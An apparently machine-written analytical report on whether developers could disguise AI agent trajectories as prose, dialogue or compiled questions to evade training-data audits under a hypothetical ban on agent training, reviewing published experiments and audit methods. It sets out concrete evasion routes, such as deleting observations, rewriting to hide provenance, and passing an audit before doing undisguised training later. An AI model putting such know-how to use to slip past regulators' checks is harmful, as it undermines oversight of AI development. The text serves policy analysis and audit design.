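# Disguising agent trajectories as ordinary text, and whether training-data audits can detect it

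## What an agent trajectory contains and what an auditor looks for

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps. At each step, the model issues a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. An agent trajectory is the record of one such episode, made up of the task followed by alternating commands and results. Developers collect trajectories and train new models on them, since a model that imitates enough good episodes gets better at this kind of work. A government that wanted to permit AI tools but forbid autonomous agents might therefore have auditors search developers' training data for trajectories. A developer determined to evade the rule could use disguised data, which is training text derived from trajectories and altered so that it no longer looks like them.

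It is unclear whether an audit could still catch such text. No published experiment appears to have disguised trajectories and then tested whether auditors could find them. Most of the evidence comes from work with other aims, such as training better agents or detecting copied text, so applying it to disguised data takes some inference.

### The tool-only rule

The hypothetical rule allows a developer to build models that answer questions, translate or write code on request, but not to train a model to have agentic skill. Agentic skill is the ability to pursue a task over many steps by acting, reading the result and adjusting.

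Most existing proposals of this kind are looser than the tool-only rule. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the online AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues for "Tool AI" that stays under human control. It would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but allow those with only one of these properties or, with more care, two. A bot that bids in auctions would stay legal because it is autonomous but narrow. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the tool-only rule. It argues for general systems that have superhuman ability but no volition of their own.

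It is hard to define precisely what counts as agentic. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), a study of 22 agentic systems, counted a system as agentic if it was publicly available and interactive, ran multi-step workflows, and called tools or executed actions. A regulator could borrow the last two criteria, but a chatbot that looks up an exchange rate also calls a tool, and "multi-step" is a matter of degree. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, built one of the first training sets of trajectories from several kinds of agent task. Its episodes of simulated housework averaged 13.5 turns, while its database episodes averaged only about two. A rule that required at least five steps, for example, would exclude typical database episodes even though the dataset is openly labelled as agent data.

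The main reason to read training data, instead of simply restricting products, is that a model is very easy to turn into an agent. Anyone who holds the model can do it with a short program that passes the model's output to a terminal and feeds the result back. The legal paper *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues, largely from data protection law, that policies for reviewing an AI system's decisions are not enough and that technical means have to restrict what the system can do. Keeping agentic skill out of the model would be one such restriction, though the paper does not propose it, and the training data is a natural place to check whether this has been done.

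A serious objection is that a model that has never seen a trajectory may already have some agentic skill. When Zeng and colleagues compared errors before and after agent training, they found that training had mostly removed basic mistakes, such as badly formatted commands, repeated output and refusals to answer. They took this as a sign that the original model already had the ability. If so, a model trained on a dataset without trajectories could still have agentic skill.

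### What present laws and proposals require

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the main survey of how governments could check each other's AI development, does not try to police agents. Scher and Thiergart say that rules would ideally ban dangerous development specifically, but they call this goal "currently intractable" because the dangers are so poorly understood. They propose instead to check whether known AI chips are taking part in a large training run, which can be measured. Inspectors would count chips, set aside those too weak to matter, and confirm what the rest were doing. Scher and Thiergart do not expect this substitute to last. They think that much of the danger will come from later training or from the use of existing models, and that better algorithms will make dangerous runs smaller.

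Agent training can take so little compute that a compute limit misses it. Zeng and colleagues trained a model of 70 billion parameters on 1,866 trajectories, in sequences of at most 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over those trajectories takes at most about 3 × 10^18 operations. A bill now before the US House of Representatives applies to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, roughly three million times as many. The threshold covers the whole system, so further training of an already large model would not escape the bill, but the threshold cannot distinguish a developer who adds agentic skill from one who improves the model's French.

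That bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, one of several efforts in the United States and Britain that *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described in September. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar define the forbidden systems by what they can do and would have a new federal agency monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lifecycle. The House and Senate versions are both still in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the agency could inspect powerful models before release. These measures apply to finished or half-finished models, and neither the sponsors' summary nor the press accounts mention reading training data for signs of agents.

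Other American proposals come close to calling for training-data audits but don't do so. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn has a title on "training data accountability", but its sections deal with copyright. A House discussion draft defines an "independent verification organization", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, and such a body could in principle carry out data audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, asks for laws on testing, auditing and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals in more detail and does not include a training-data audit, though evaluators with an employee's access could presumably ask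 to see the data. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had "largely stalled" by the end of November. The European Union, China and the American states have their own rules, which may differ.

### The parts of a trajectory

A trajectory with T rounds can take the form

(x, a1, o1, a2, o2, …, aT, oT)

where x is the task, each a is an action by the model and each o is an observation, meaning whatever the environment returns after the action: terminal output, the contents of a file, a web page. Researchers vary the details. Zeng and colleagues wrote each episode as a conversation between a user and a model, with a final reward between 0 and 1 for how well the model completed the task. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, trained agents to search the web and put a written thought before every action.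 In the notation above, such a thought counts as part of the action.

In an invented episode, the task x is "One of the tests for this billing program fails. Find the fault and fix it."

| Round | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests: `pytest tests/test_invoice.py` | 3 passed, 1 failed. `invoice_total(100, 0.10)` returned 99.90; the test expected 90.00 |
| 2 | Search for the function: `grep -rn -A 1 "def invoice_total" billing/` | The function starts on line 13 of `billing/invoice.py`. Line 14 is `return subtotal - discount` |
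| 3 | Change line 14 to `return subtotal * (1 - discount)` and run the tests again | 4 passed |

The program wrongly treats a 10 per cent discount as ten cents. The agent cannot write the correction until it has learned the name of the function from the first observation and the faulty line from the second.

### How trajectories enter training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses or actions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

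A developer can train a model on recorded trajectories at any stage before reinforcement learning, and those are the stages where disguising them makes sense. During reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories, so the developer's stored data may contain only tasks, a simulated environment and a scoring program, with no finished episodes to read. An auditor who asked only for training text would miss agent training done this way, so a tool-only rule would also have to cover training environments.

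In the earlier stages, training pushes the model to lower a loss of the form

L = − Σ m(i) · log p( w(i) | w(1), …, w(i−1) )

where w(i) is the i-th token and p is the probability that the model gives it after reading everything before it. The factor m(i) is the loss mask. Where it is 1, the model learns to predict the token; where it is 0, the model reads the token as context and nothing more. In SFT on the bug-fix episode, the mask would be 1 on the three actions and 0 on the task and the observations. Zeng and colleagues computed the loss only on the model's own output, and Li and colleagues likewise masked the observations, since they wanted the model to learn how to decide and not how to imitate web pages. In pre-training and mid-training developers usually apply no such mask, and a model that trained on the episode there would also learn to predict what the terminal prints.

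An auditor should ask for the mask along with the text. If the mask switches on and off several times within one document, the document probably alternates between a model's output and text from another source, even if no labels mark the change.

Quantity matters too, because a model can learn a lot from a little agent data. Zeng and colleagues combined 1,866 trajectories with about 60,000 ordinary conversations and gave the trajectories a weight of one fifth in training. Their largest model roughly matched GPT-3.5, then a leading commercial model, on kinds of agent tasks it had not trained on. The result is old and the models are weak by today's standards, but WebSailor's first training stage also needed only a little over 2,000 examples before reinforcement learning. Trajectories make up about 3 per cent of the documents in a collection like Zeng and colleagues', so an auditor who reads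 100 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the same trajectories were spread among a billion pre-training documents, an auditor who read 100,000 at random would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding any. How much a model would learn from trajectories that sparse is a separate question.

### What gives a raw trajectory away

An unaltered trajectory is easy to recognise because a simple text search would find most of its distinctive features. It usually has role labels that show which passages come from the model and which from the environment; Li and colleagues wrapped every thought, action and observation in its own tags. It also contains tool calls, which give a function's name and arguments in a fixed syntax, and a lot of machine output, such as test results, directory listings and error messages.

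None of these features proves much alone. Ordinary chat data also has role labels, and Zeng and colleagues put their trajectories and everyday conversations into one common format. Software manuals contain tool calls, and programmers often paste error messages into public forums. The combination, repeated over thousands of documents, would make an auditor suspicious.

Actions in a trajectory also depend on earlier output, though this is less visible than labels or syntax. In the bug-fix episode, the third action is nearly impossible to guess from the task alone but fairly easy to guess after the second observation. An auditor with a language model could measure this by comparing p(a3 | x) with p(a3 | x, a1, o1, a2, o2). A large gap at step after step means that the text records someone or something reacting to results. Human debugging diaries would show the same gap, so it can't establish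 whether an agent wrote the text. The dependence is probably harder to remove than labels or syntax, though, because agentic skill consists of reacting to results, and a disguise that removed the dependence might well remove what a model could learn from the text.

An auditor can't learn much from signs of editing, because honest developers rewrite trajectories too. Li and colleagues, for example, replaced the long-winded thoughts of the model that had produced their episodes with shorter ones written by a second model, to improve training.

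### Text, origin and model

An auditor can examine the text itself, where it came from, or the model that trained on it. Reading the text is the most direct method and needs the least cooperation, but it covers only the declared data, meaning the dataset the developer says it used. Even a careful reading will find nothing if the developer hands over the wrong dataset.

To trace where training data came from, an auditor asks for a provenance record, a checkable account of each document's source and how the developer altered it. This matters because a paragraph about a discount error could look innocent and still derive from the terminal session in the table above. Making trajectories also requires equipment and leaves discarded material. Zeng and colleagues started with 35,341 task instructions and ended with 1,866 trajectories, and they needed environments for running episodes and a way to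 score them. A developer who claims never to have produced trajectories would have to explain any such equipment. An auditor could check whether the declared data produced the actual model by using replay, which reruns parts of the training to see whether they yield the same model. Scher and Thiergart discuss this kind of partial re-running, and proof-of-training-data schemes have the same goal.

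An auditor can test the trained model instead of reading the training documents. The auditor gives the model tools and tasks and watches what it does, perhaps after a short, fixed round of agent training meant to bring out hidden ability (elicitation fine-tuning). Success shows that the model has the skill, but not how it learned it. Models seem to pick up some of this skill from ordinary text, so a good score would not by itself prove that a developer used disguised data.

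For each disguise, then, the auditor needs to know how much agentic skill a model still gains from the altered text, and what evidence of the trajectories remains in the text, its origin or the model. A disguise threatens the rule only if models can still learn the skill from the text, and the threat grows as less evidence remains.

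## Rewriting trajectories as prose, dialogue or questions and answers

A developer can disguise a trajectory by having a language model reword it as a story, a conversation or a set of questions with answers. This removes the role labels and tool calls that a text search would find, but can keep most of the content. How much agentic skill a model learns from the new text probably depends on whether the text still links each observation to the action that followed.

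### One episode in three forms

A narrative version of the bug-fix episode might describe a programmer who runs the billing tests and sees that a 10 per cent discount on 100 produces 99.90. She finds the function that calculates totals, notices that it subtracts the discount as if it were a sum of money, changes the line and watches all four tests pass. The narrative omits the exact commands, but each observation still comes before the action it prompted, so a model that learns to predict this text gets some practice in working out a repair from the evidence. An incident report might lose this benefit by opening with "A wrong formula on line 14 caused the failure", because a model could then predict the repair without using any of the later evidence.

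Rewritten as a conversation, the same episode looks like technical support. A user reports the failed test, an assistant asks to see the function, the user pastes it in, and the assistant suggests a correction. The dialogue keeps nearly the same alternation between action and observation, but a person supplies the observations instead of a terminal. Public forums contain many real exchanges like this.

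A compiled example is a question-and-answer item built from the contents of a trajectory. One built from this episode might show the source file and the test output and ask what `invoice_total(200, 0.25)` returned before the repair. The answer is 199.75, though a correct function would return 150. A model has to combine evidence to answer correctly, but it doesn't have to decide where to look, because whoever compiled the item already picked the relevant file.

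The gap between p(a3 | x) and p(a3 | x, a1, o1, a2, o2) would probably remain if the trajectory were rewritten as a conversation or as a narrative told in order. A compiled example has no third action to predict, so an auditor could not measure the gap there.

### Tool-call syntax and ordinary dialogue

Models seem to need little tool-call syntax to learn agentic skill, and too much of it may even hinder learning. In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama2-7B, a small model for that period, on a collection modelled on that of Zeng and colleagues. The model learned the trajectories' fixed template very quickly, with the loss on the formatted parts falling to about 0.04, but it still predicted the contents badly, with a loss of about 0.54. The researchers concluded that it was memorising the layout rather than learning the reasoning.

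To correct this, Chen and colleagues rewrote the trajectories as ordinary dialogue. They replaced the template's labelled fields for thought, action and input with several turns of conversation, in which short prompts elicited each piece of information in words. The model's score rose from 61.8 to 64.9 on T-Eval, a test of tool use, and from 25.4 to 27.9 on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia article.

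The comparison isn't quite fair, because the dialogue version contained 37.3 million tokens and the original only 19.2 million. But Chen and colleagues later reduced the share of material that the model learned easily, which cut the dialogue data to 18.1 million tokens, and the scores rose further, to 66.3 and 28.5. That version also differed from the original in its balance of skills, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from format alone. Still, the results show that a model can improve as an agent when most of the template is removed from its training data.

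The dialogue data still contained some of the old syntax, because Chen and colleagues added examples that explicitly asked for the old formats so that the model could still produce them on request. Halving the instruction-following part of the data, which contained these examples, barely changed the scores. T-Eval rose by one point and HotpotQA fell by 0.4. An auditor should therefore not expect tool-call syntax to make up a large share of a dataset that teaches agentic skill. A handful of examples might be enough, although a text search can find exact strings even when there are only a few.

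### Planning text and decision text

Dialogue of this kind still records what an agent did. By contrast, the mid-training data for AgentFounder, a web-research agent (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), included plans that no agent ever carried out.

The developers started with a store of facts from web pages, old search results and discarded trajectories, and had a language model combine them into difficult questions. One example used three news items about Paris: visitor numbers at the Louvre, an outbreak of bedbugs, and aircraft orders at the 2025 Paris Air Show. The model turned these into a question about which buyer had placed as many firm orders as options, describing the city, year and event only indirectly. A model then analysed the question and proposed a first step, such as a web search, but did not carry it out. The developers already knew which facts the answer required, so another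 model could judge whether the proposed step would probably find them, and they discarded the plans that failed. They also produced step-by-step arguments from the facts to the answer, again without using any tools.

Producing planning text of this sort takes only a language model and a collection of facts, so an auditor looking for equipment that runs and scores episodes would find none.

AgentFounder's other kind of text started with real trajectories. At each step, a model wrote several alternatives to what the agent had done, and the developers shuffled the real action in among them. For each step, the text listed the options, the agent's choice and the real result. It ended by stating whether the whole attempt had succeeded. This format keeps every observation in its original place before the next decision, and is the closest to a narrative of any tested in the experiments described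 here.

Su and colleagues compared models with and without this mid-training. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included openly formatted agent trajectories. The scores are the percentage of tasks a model solved on its first attempt. BrowseComp contains questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and GAIA contains mixed tasks for a general assistant.

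| Mid-training text | Tokens | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 67.0 |
| Planning and reasoning text | 50 billion | 31.4 | 37.0 | 72.8 |
| The same, partly replaced by decision text | 50 billion | 31.4 | 40.1 | 69.9 |

Planning text improved all three scores even though it contained no replies from an environment. Adding text from real trajectories left one score level, raised another by 3.1 points and lowered the third by 2.9. Developers may therefore gain little from rewriting real episodes when invented plans work as well, but the experiment lacks two comparisons that would settle this. It included no model trained on 50 billion tokens of plain text, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training alone. It also included no model trained on the same trajectories in their raw form.

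No reader would mistake any of this text for ordinary writing, because it openly discusses searches and page visits. AgentFounder's developers wanted a better agent and had no reason to disguise the data.

### Trajectories made from ordinary documents

Models can also turn prose into trajectories. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built GEM, a system that makes trajectories out of ordinary web pages. They sampled about 250,000 passages from a large collection of filtered web text, and a model identified about 14 per cent of them as describing multi-step operations with an app, a website or a machine.

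For each of these passages, a model listed the steps and invented a software tool for each one. A second model then wrote a complete exchange between a user and an agent, including made-up output from the tools, which did not exist. One passage about photo editing limited font sizes to between 8 and 96 points. In GEM's trajectory based on that passage, the agent asks for missing details, refuses a font that is too large and offers a permitted size, and switches to another printer when the first one fails.

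Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 10,000 of these invented trajectories. Its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool use over a long exchange, rose from 28.35 to 44.88. Most of that gain depended on a refinement stage, in which a model made the users' requests vaguer, the chains of tool calls longer and the tool output more realistic. Without refinement, the score reached only 32.50. Refinement added less for the smaller Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 18.00 to 26.00 without it and to 30.25 with it.

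GEM makes it hard to separate agent data from ordinary text. A rule that treated every description of a multi-step operation as agent data would flag about one web passage in seven, including many instruction manuals. A narrower rule would miss text that a model can easily convert into trajectories. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do the conversion in one step. Qwen3-8B scored 28.38 after training on that model's output, not far below the 30.25 it reached with the full process. An auditor who finds only how-to articles in a dataset therefore needs to know whether the developer trained on the articles themselves or on something made from them.

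The results also give a reason to doubt that models learn as much from prose as from trajectories. Qwen3-32B had almost certainly read a lot of procedural web text during pre-training, yet it gained more than 16 points when trained on similar text converted into trajectories. Models may learn less from a description of a procedure than from an exchange in which an agent has to react to each result. Or Qwen3-32B may have gained mainly from imitating GLM-4.6, the stronger model that wrote the exchanges and added errors, refusals and clarifying questions that the web pages did not contain. Xu and colleagues did not train a model on the original passages, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

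### Questions compiled from an agent's evidence

Compiled examples remove more of the agent's behaviour than a narrative or a conversation does. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, a different group from the developers of AgentFounder, collected everything that an agent had found in the course of an episode, put it in one long document and trained a model to answer the original question directly. In the notation used for the bug-fix episode, the conversion is

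(x, a1, o1, …, aT, oT) → (x, C), r, y

where C is a shuffled collection of evidence from the episode, r is a written chain of reasoning and y is the final answer. The model reads x and C and learns to predict only r and y. All the intermediate actions have gone.

One of their examples began with a question about a song by a French new-wave group. A French black-metal band had covered the song as a bonus track on an album, and it also appeared on two of the new-wave group's live albums. The agent ran three searches, opened one page after each, and answered "Les Tzars". The compiled example has the same question and answer, but between them it puts the three pages in a different order, along with search results that the agent never opened.

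The unopened results include a page on treating eating disorders, presumably because the black-metal band is called Anorexia Nervosa and the search engine matched the name to the illness. A person writing a reading exercise about French pop music would be unlikely to include that page. An auditor could infer from oddities like this that the documents came from an automated search, but not that an agent ran it, since anyone can save a page of search results.

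Software episodes are handled more like the bug-fix example. The evidence is the files that the correct repair changed and other files that the agent inspected along the way. Su and colleagues needed a chain of reasoning for each example and tried to get it from another model, but that model could solve only about 10 per cent of the software problems directly. They therefore gave it the correct repair and had it write reasoning that led there, so the reasoning, like that in an incident report, was written with the answer already known.

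The group compiled 10,802 trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on them. The model's score rose from 50.19 to 68.28 on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right passage among similar ones in a long conversation, and from 69.92 to 77.51 on GraphWalks, which tests whether it can trace connections through a long list of links. Both benchmarks test reading, so the gains show that a model can learn something useful from an agent's evidence without seeing the agent's actions, but they don't show that it becomes a better agent.

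### TrajLong's three kinds of question

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested compiled examples on agent tasks in *TRAJLONG*. They turned trajectories from real software and office work into three kinds of training example, which differ greatly in how much of the original transcript they keep.

*Retrieval* keeps the whole cleaned-up transcript and adds questions that ask for an exact copy of something in it, so an auditor would see an ordinary trajectory followed by questions. In one example, an agent does marketing work for an online shop, and the question asks for the fifth result of a particular search. The fourth result opens with the same words, so the model has to find the right position as well as the right topic.

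*MultidocQA* discards the conversation and the sequence of actions. A program gathers file contents, web pages and command output into numbered items and shuffles the sources. A model then writes questions that take several items to answer. One example contained 111 items, about 107,000 tokens, from work on a phone app. The question was which screen a user with the role "designer" would see after logging in. One file showed that only the role "admin" counted as an administrator, and a second file sent administrators to one screen and everyone else to another. The invoice question described earlier is of this type.

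*State Tracking* keeps the transcript and asks about files that change over time. The developers take a complete version of a file, s(0), and apply each successful edit e(t) in turn:

s(t) = U(s(t−1), e(t))

where U is the operation of making the edit. This lets them compute the right answer without relying on a model's judgement. Some questions ask for the full text of a file at a given moment, and others ask which edit added or removed a certain passage. In one example, an agent made two edits to a style sheet while adding font-size settings, and the question asked which of them had last written the new settings. The answer was the first, because the second edit changed a different part of the file. When a question asks for the full text of a file, the transcript stops before the agent next reads that file, since otherwise the model could simply copy the answer.

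Peng and colleagues mid-trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 40 billion tokens. Ten billion came from trajectories, either raw or compiled, and 30 billion came from a fixed mix of code, books, papers, web pages, mathematics, instructions and logs. Every model then had the same supervised fine-tuning. The tests included SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real faults in software projects, and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Scores are averages over three attempts.

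| Trajectory text in mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 42.13 | 24.21 |
| Raw web-search trajectories | 50.27 | 31.37 |
| Raw software trajectories | 52.40 | 34.38 |
| Both kinds of raw trajectory | 53.60 | 35.93 |
| Retrieval only | 50.87 | 32.15 |
| MultidocQA only | 52.13 | 35.11 |
| State Tracking only | 53.07 | 35.89 |
| All three kinds of compiled example | 54.40 | 36.43 |

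Compiled examples did as well as raw trajectories. Their 0.8-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is four of the benchmark's 500 tasks, too few to show that they did better. The MultidocQA result matters more for a tool-only rule, because that version leaves out the agent's sequence of actions. Compared with no mid-training, it raised scores by 10.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10.9 on SWE-bench Pro, against 11.5 and 11.7 for raw trajectories. Retrieval scored lowest of the compiled versions on both tests, even though it keeps the entire transcript. Taken at face value, these results mean a developer could remove the record of what an agent did and keep about nine-tenths of the benefit.

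### How far TrajLong's result applies to disguised data

That reading overstates the effect of the disguise, because Peng and colleagues report no run on the background text alone. The model without mid-training missed the 30 billion background tokens, including 9.4 billion tokens of code, as well as the 10 billion from trajectories. Some of the improvement on software tasks must be due to the background text, and the published figures don't show how much. Raw web-search trajectories contain little or no software repair, yet the model trained with them scored about eight points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the one without mid-training. That gain may come from the background text, from practice with very long documents or from habits that carry over between kinds of agent work. If a background-only model also scored around 50, each of the three kinds of compiled example would account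 for only one to three points.

A second comparison by the same group avoids this difficulty. They skipped mid-training and replaced 30 per cent of the fine-tuning data with compiled examples, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 24.21 to 31.11, or to 27.22 when they used the published ACC examples instead. ACC's examples contain no intermediate actions, and they replaced data that was mostly open agent trajectories, so the three-point gain is a modest but fairly clean sign that evidence-only questions can help an agent. But ACC's examples lowered the score on BrowseComp from 12.53 to 10.16 and barely changed the score on a test of building whole software packages.

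All of these models were also trained on undisguised trajectories. The developers report that about 92 per cent of the tokens in the standard fine-tuning mixture came from datasets of tool use, web search and software work. That fine-tuning would itself violate a tool-only rule, and an auditor could find it with a text search. The experiments show that compiled examples prepare a model to benefit from training on undisguised agent trajectories, but not what a model could do with compiled examples alone. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because even a small amount of agent data can have a large effect. A developer might mid-train on disguised data, pass an audit, and leave the undisguised training to a customer or to a later, much smaller run.

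Before fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues gave the mid-trained models multiple-choice questions about agent work. One set showed the history of a web-search task and asked which of six actions should come next, which roughly tests whether p(a3 | x, a1, o1, a2, o2) favours the right action. The MultidocQA model did better on this set than the model trained on raw trajectories. It was also the only model trained on compiled examples that improved on questions about how to continue after a tool had failed. The State Tracking model, whose examples showed all the actions, did worse than the raw-trajectory model on both sets. Each set had only about 200 questions, so small differences could be due to chance, and choosing from a list is much easier than acting. Still, the results fit the idea that a model can learn to weigh evidence about the next step from text that never shows an agent acting.

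Whether this counts as agentic skill is debatable. An agent works through long histories, so any training that improves the use of long documents should make it more effective. A developer could get some of the same benefit from legal contracts or scientific papers, and a tool-only rule could hardly forbid reading exercises. Peng and colleagues attribute their results to demands shared by long-document reasoning and agent work. If so, an auditor who wanted to prevent the gain would have to object to much more than text derived from trajectories.

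Finally, TrajLong's examples are poorly disguised. Retrieval and State Tracking contain complete transcripts, with tool calls and results, and the published State Tracking example has markers at both ends labeling it as a trajectory. MultidocQA contains no transcript but is full of raw tool output, including several successive versions of the same file, so a reader would notice that someone or something had been editing the software. Rewriting this evidence in smoother language might hide its origin, but it would also change the details the questions depend on, and Peng and colleagues did not try it. Their handling of the data shows that a developer can track where compiled examples came from. When a single question overlapped with a benchmark, they removed the source trajectory and every other question made from it, which required a record linking them.

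### Rewriting that makes text harder to learn from

In the experiments described so far, developers rewrote trajectories to make them better training data. Companies that sell access to reasoning models sometimes want customers to be able to read a model's reasoning without competitors being able to train a model on it. Research on this problem shows that a text can keep its information and still lose much of its value for training.

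*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called PART that makes two changes to a model's written reasoning. It removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and it puts each intermediate conclusion before the argument for it. By a measure of approximate matching, 91 per cent of the pieces of the original reasoning had a counterpart in the PART version, compared with 18 per cent in a summary. Most participants in a small survey found the rewritten version about as informative as the original. But a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 46.88 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after training on the rewritten reasoning, compared with 54.17 after training on the original, a difference of about two problems out of thirty.

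The explanation for the first change comes from the way in which models learn. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p(y), the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores has the squared length

Σ p(i)² + 1 − 2p(y)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. This is close to zero when the model already expects the right token and large when the token surprises it. Remarks like "Wait" are hard to predict, so they have a strong influence on training even though they tell a reader almost nothing. The second change works differently. A model cannot usually produce a difficult conclusion in a single step, and if the conclusion comes first, the model has to guess it before it has worked through the argument.

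Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) achieved much larger effects in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, and they regard PART's effect as limited by comparison. They used one language model to search for instructions that would make another model rewrite reasoning in the most damaging way, and they judged each instruction by how badly sample student models did after training on the results. The rewritten text stayed coherent and its final answers stayed correct, but the students' accuracy fell by up to 61.3 per cent, with larger drops for stronger students.

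Rewritten trajectories may still teach well. Ma and colleagues searched for harmful rewrites and kept the worst, but a developer hiding trajectories would choose the rewrites that did the least harm. The experiments also used mathematical reasoning, where every step follows from the text before it, so disturbing the order can break the whole chain. In a trajectory, new information arrives from the environment after each action, and a rewritten version can still report it at the right moment. The student models in these experiments also learned to reason from the altered text itself, while the models in the AgentFounder and TrajLong experiments went on to train on open trajectories, which might repair some of the damage.

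People often tell a story with the outcome in mind, and reports commonly begin with the conclusion. PART's second change likewise puts conclusions first in mathematical reasoning, and PART as a whole made the reasoning harder to learn from. A retelling of the bug-fix episode that reveals the faulty line at the start might fail to teach a model to look for it, even though the retelling contains every fact in the original. ACC's software examples are a partial counterexample. They used reasoning composed with the answer already known, and the ACC collection still raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, but their reasoning came before the answer in the text. An auditor who finds the complete contents of a trajectory in a piece of prose therefore has good evidence of where the prose came from, but weaker evidence that a model learned to act from it.

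Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to place a hidden association in the reasoning, which could help auditors. Models trained on the rewritten reasoning picked up the association, and a few test questions could then reveal it with almost no false alarms. If the company whose agent produced the original trajectories had marked them this way, the mark might show up in the developer's model. But it would first have to survive the developer's own rewriting, and Ma and colleagues' main experiments train student models on the marked text without altering it further.

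### What a direct comparison would require

None of these studies trained one model on raw trajectories and another on the same trajectories retold as narrative prose. AgentFounder comes closest, but it compared its decision text with planning text, not with the original episodes. Agent-FLAN compared dialogue with the original format, but on a model that is now very old. The evidence is best for questions and answers, which TrajLong compared with raw trajectories using equal numbers of tokens.

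An experiment on disguised data would start with a single set of trajectories and produce a raw version, a narrative, a conversation and a set of questions with no tool output in them. The researchers would mix each version into the same amount of background text, train a model on each mixture, and train one more on the background text alone. They would test every model directly, then again after the same short round of agent training. If the narrative model did no better than the background model on either test, the disguise would have removed the skill along with the evidence that the text came from trajectories. The groups that did the work described here have the means to run this experiment, since Peng and colleagues have already run eight variants of their 14-billion-parameter model at the full 40 billion tokens.

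## Removing the environment's replies

The compiled examples in TrajLong and ACC keep what an agent found and drop most or all of what it did. A developer could instead keep the agent's actions and delete the observations. This would remove the test results, directory listings and error messages that make a trajectory look like machine output. It would also remove the information the agent used to choose its next action, so a model might learn much less from the remaining text.

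No published experiment appears to have trained one model on complete trajectories and another on the same trajectories with the observations removed. The closest experiments change how a model trains on observations, or use agents that received fewer observations in the first place.

### Masking and deletion

Three different operations could all go by the name of "training without observations":

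- *Observation masking* is the usual practice in SFT, with the loss mask at 0 on the observations.
- *Inspection masking* sets the loss mask to 0 on the agent's own commands when they only look at something, such as a file or a directory. The model still reads the command and the result.
- *Deletion* cuts the observations out of the document, so neither the model nor an auditor sees them.

In the second round of the bug-fix episode, the agent searches for the function `invoice_total` and gets back its location and the faulty line. The three operations treat that round differently.

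| Operation | Model learns to write the search command | Model reads the search result | Auditor can read the search result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation masking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection masking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion | Yes | No | No |

Only deletion hides anything from a reader. With either kind of masking, the developer still has an ordinary trajectory on file, and a text search would find it. Deletion also removes a clue auditors could use, a mask that switches on and off within one document, because nothing after the task needs masking once the observations are gone.

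### How much the next action depends on the output

An observation helps a learner to the extent that it makes the next action easier to predict. Information theory has a measure for this, called conditional mutual information:

I(a; o | h) = H(a | h) − H(a | h, o)

Here a is the next action, o is the observation just before it, and h is the history, everything in the episode before o. H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the action, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula gives the number of bits by which reading o reduces the uncertainty about a. This number is closely related to the gap between p(a3 | x) and p(a3 | x, a1, o1, a2, o2), but it averages over many episodes and isolates the effect of one observation.

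The same quantity limits what training can achieve. A perfect predictor has an average loss of H(a | h, o) on the next action if it can read the observation, and H(a | h) if it can't. More training on text without the observation cannot close this gap, because the text lacks the necessary information. If a developer deletes every observation in an episode, the formula still applies, with o standing for everything deleted and h for everything left.

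Suppose an agent repairing the billing program must decide whether discounts are fractions or percentages, whether dates start with the day or the month, and whether prices include tax. For each decision, the two possible fixes are equally likely, and a command's output shows which is right, so the output provides one bit of information. A learner that never sees the output has at most a 1/2 chance of making each decision correctly. If the three answers are independent, its chance of getting them all right is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Retries would help only if the learner could find out that its first choice had failed, which would itself be an observation.

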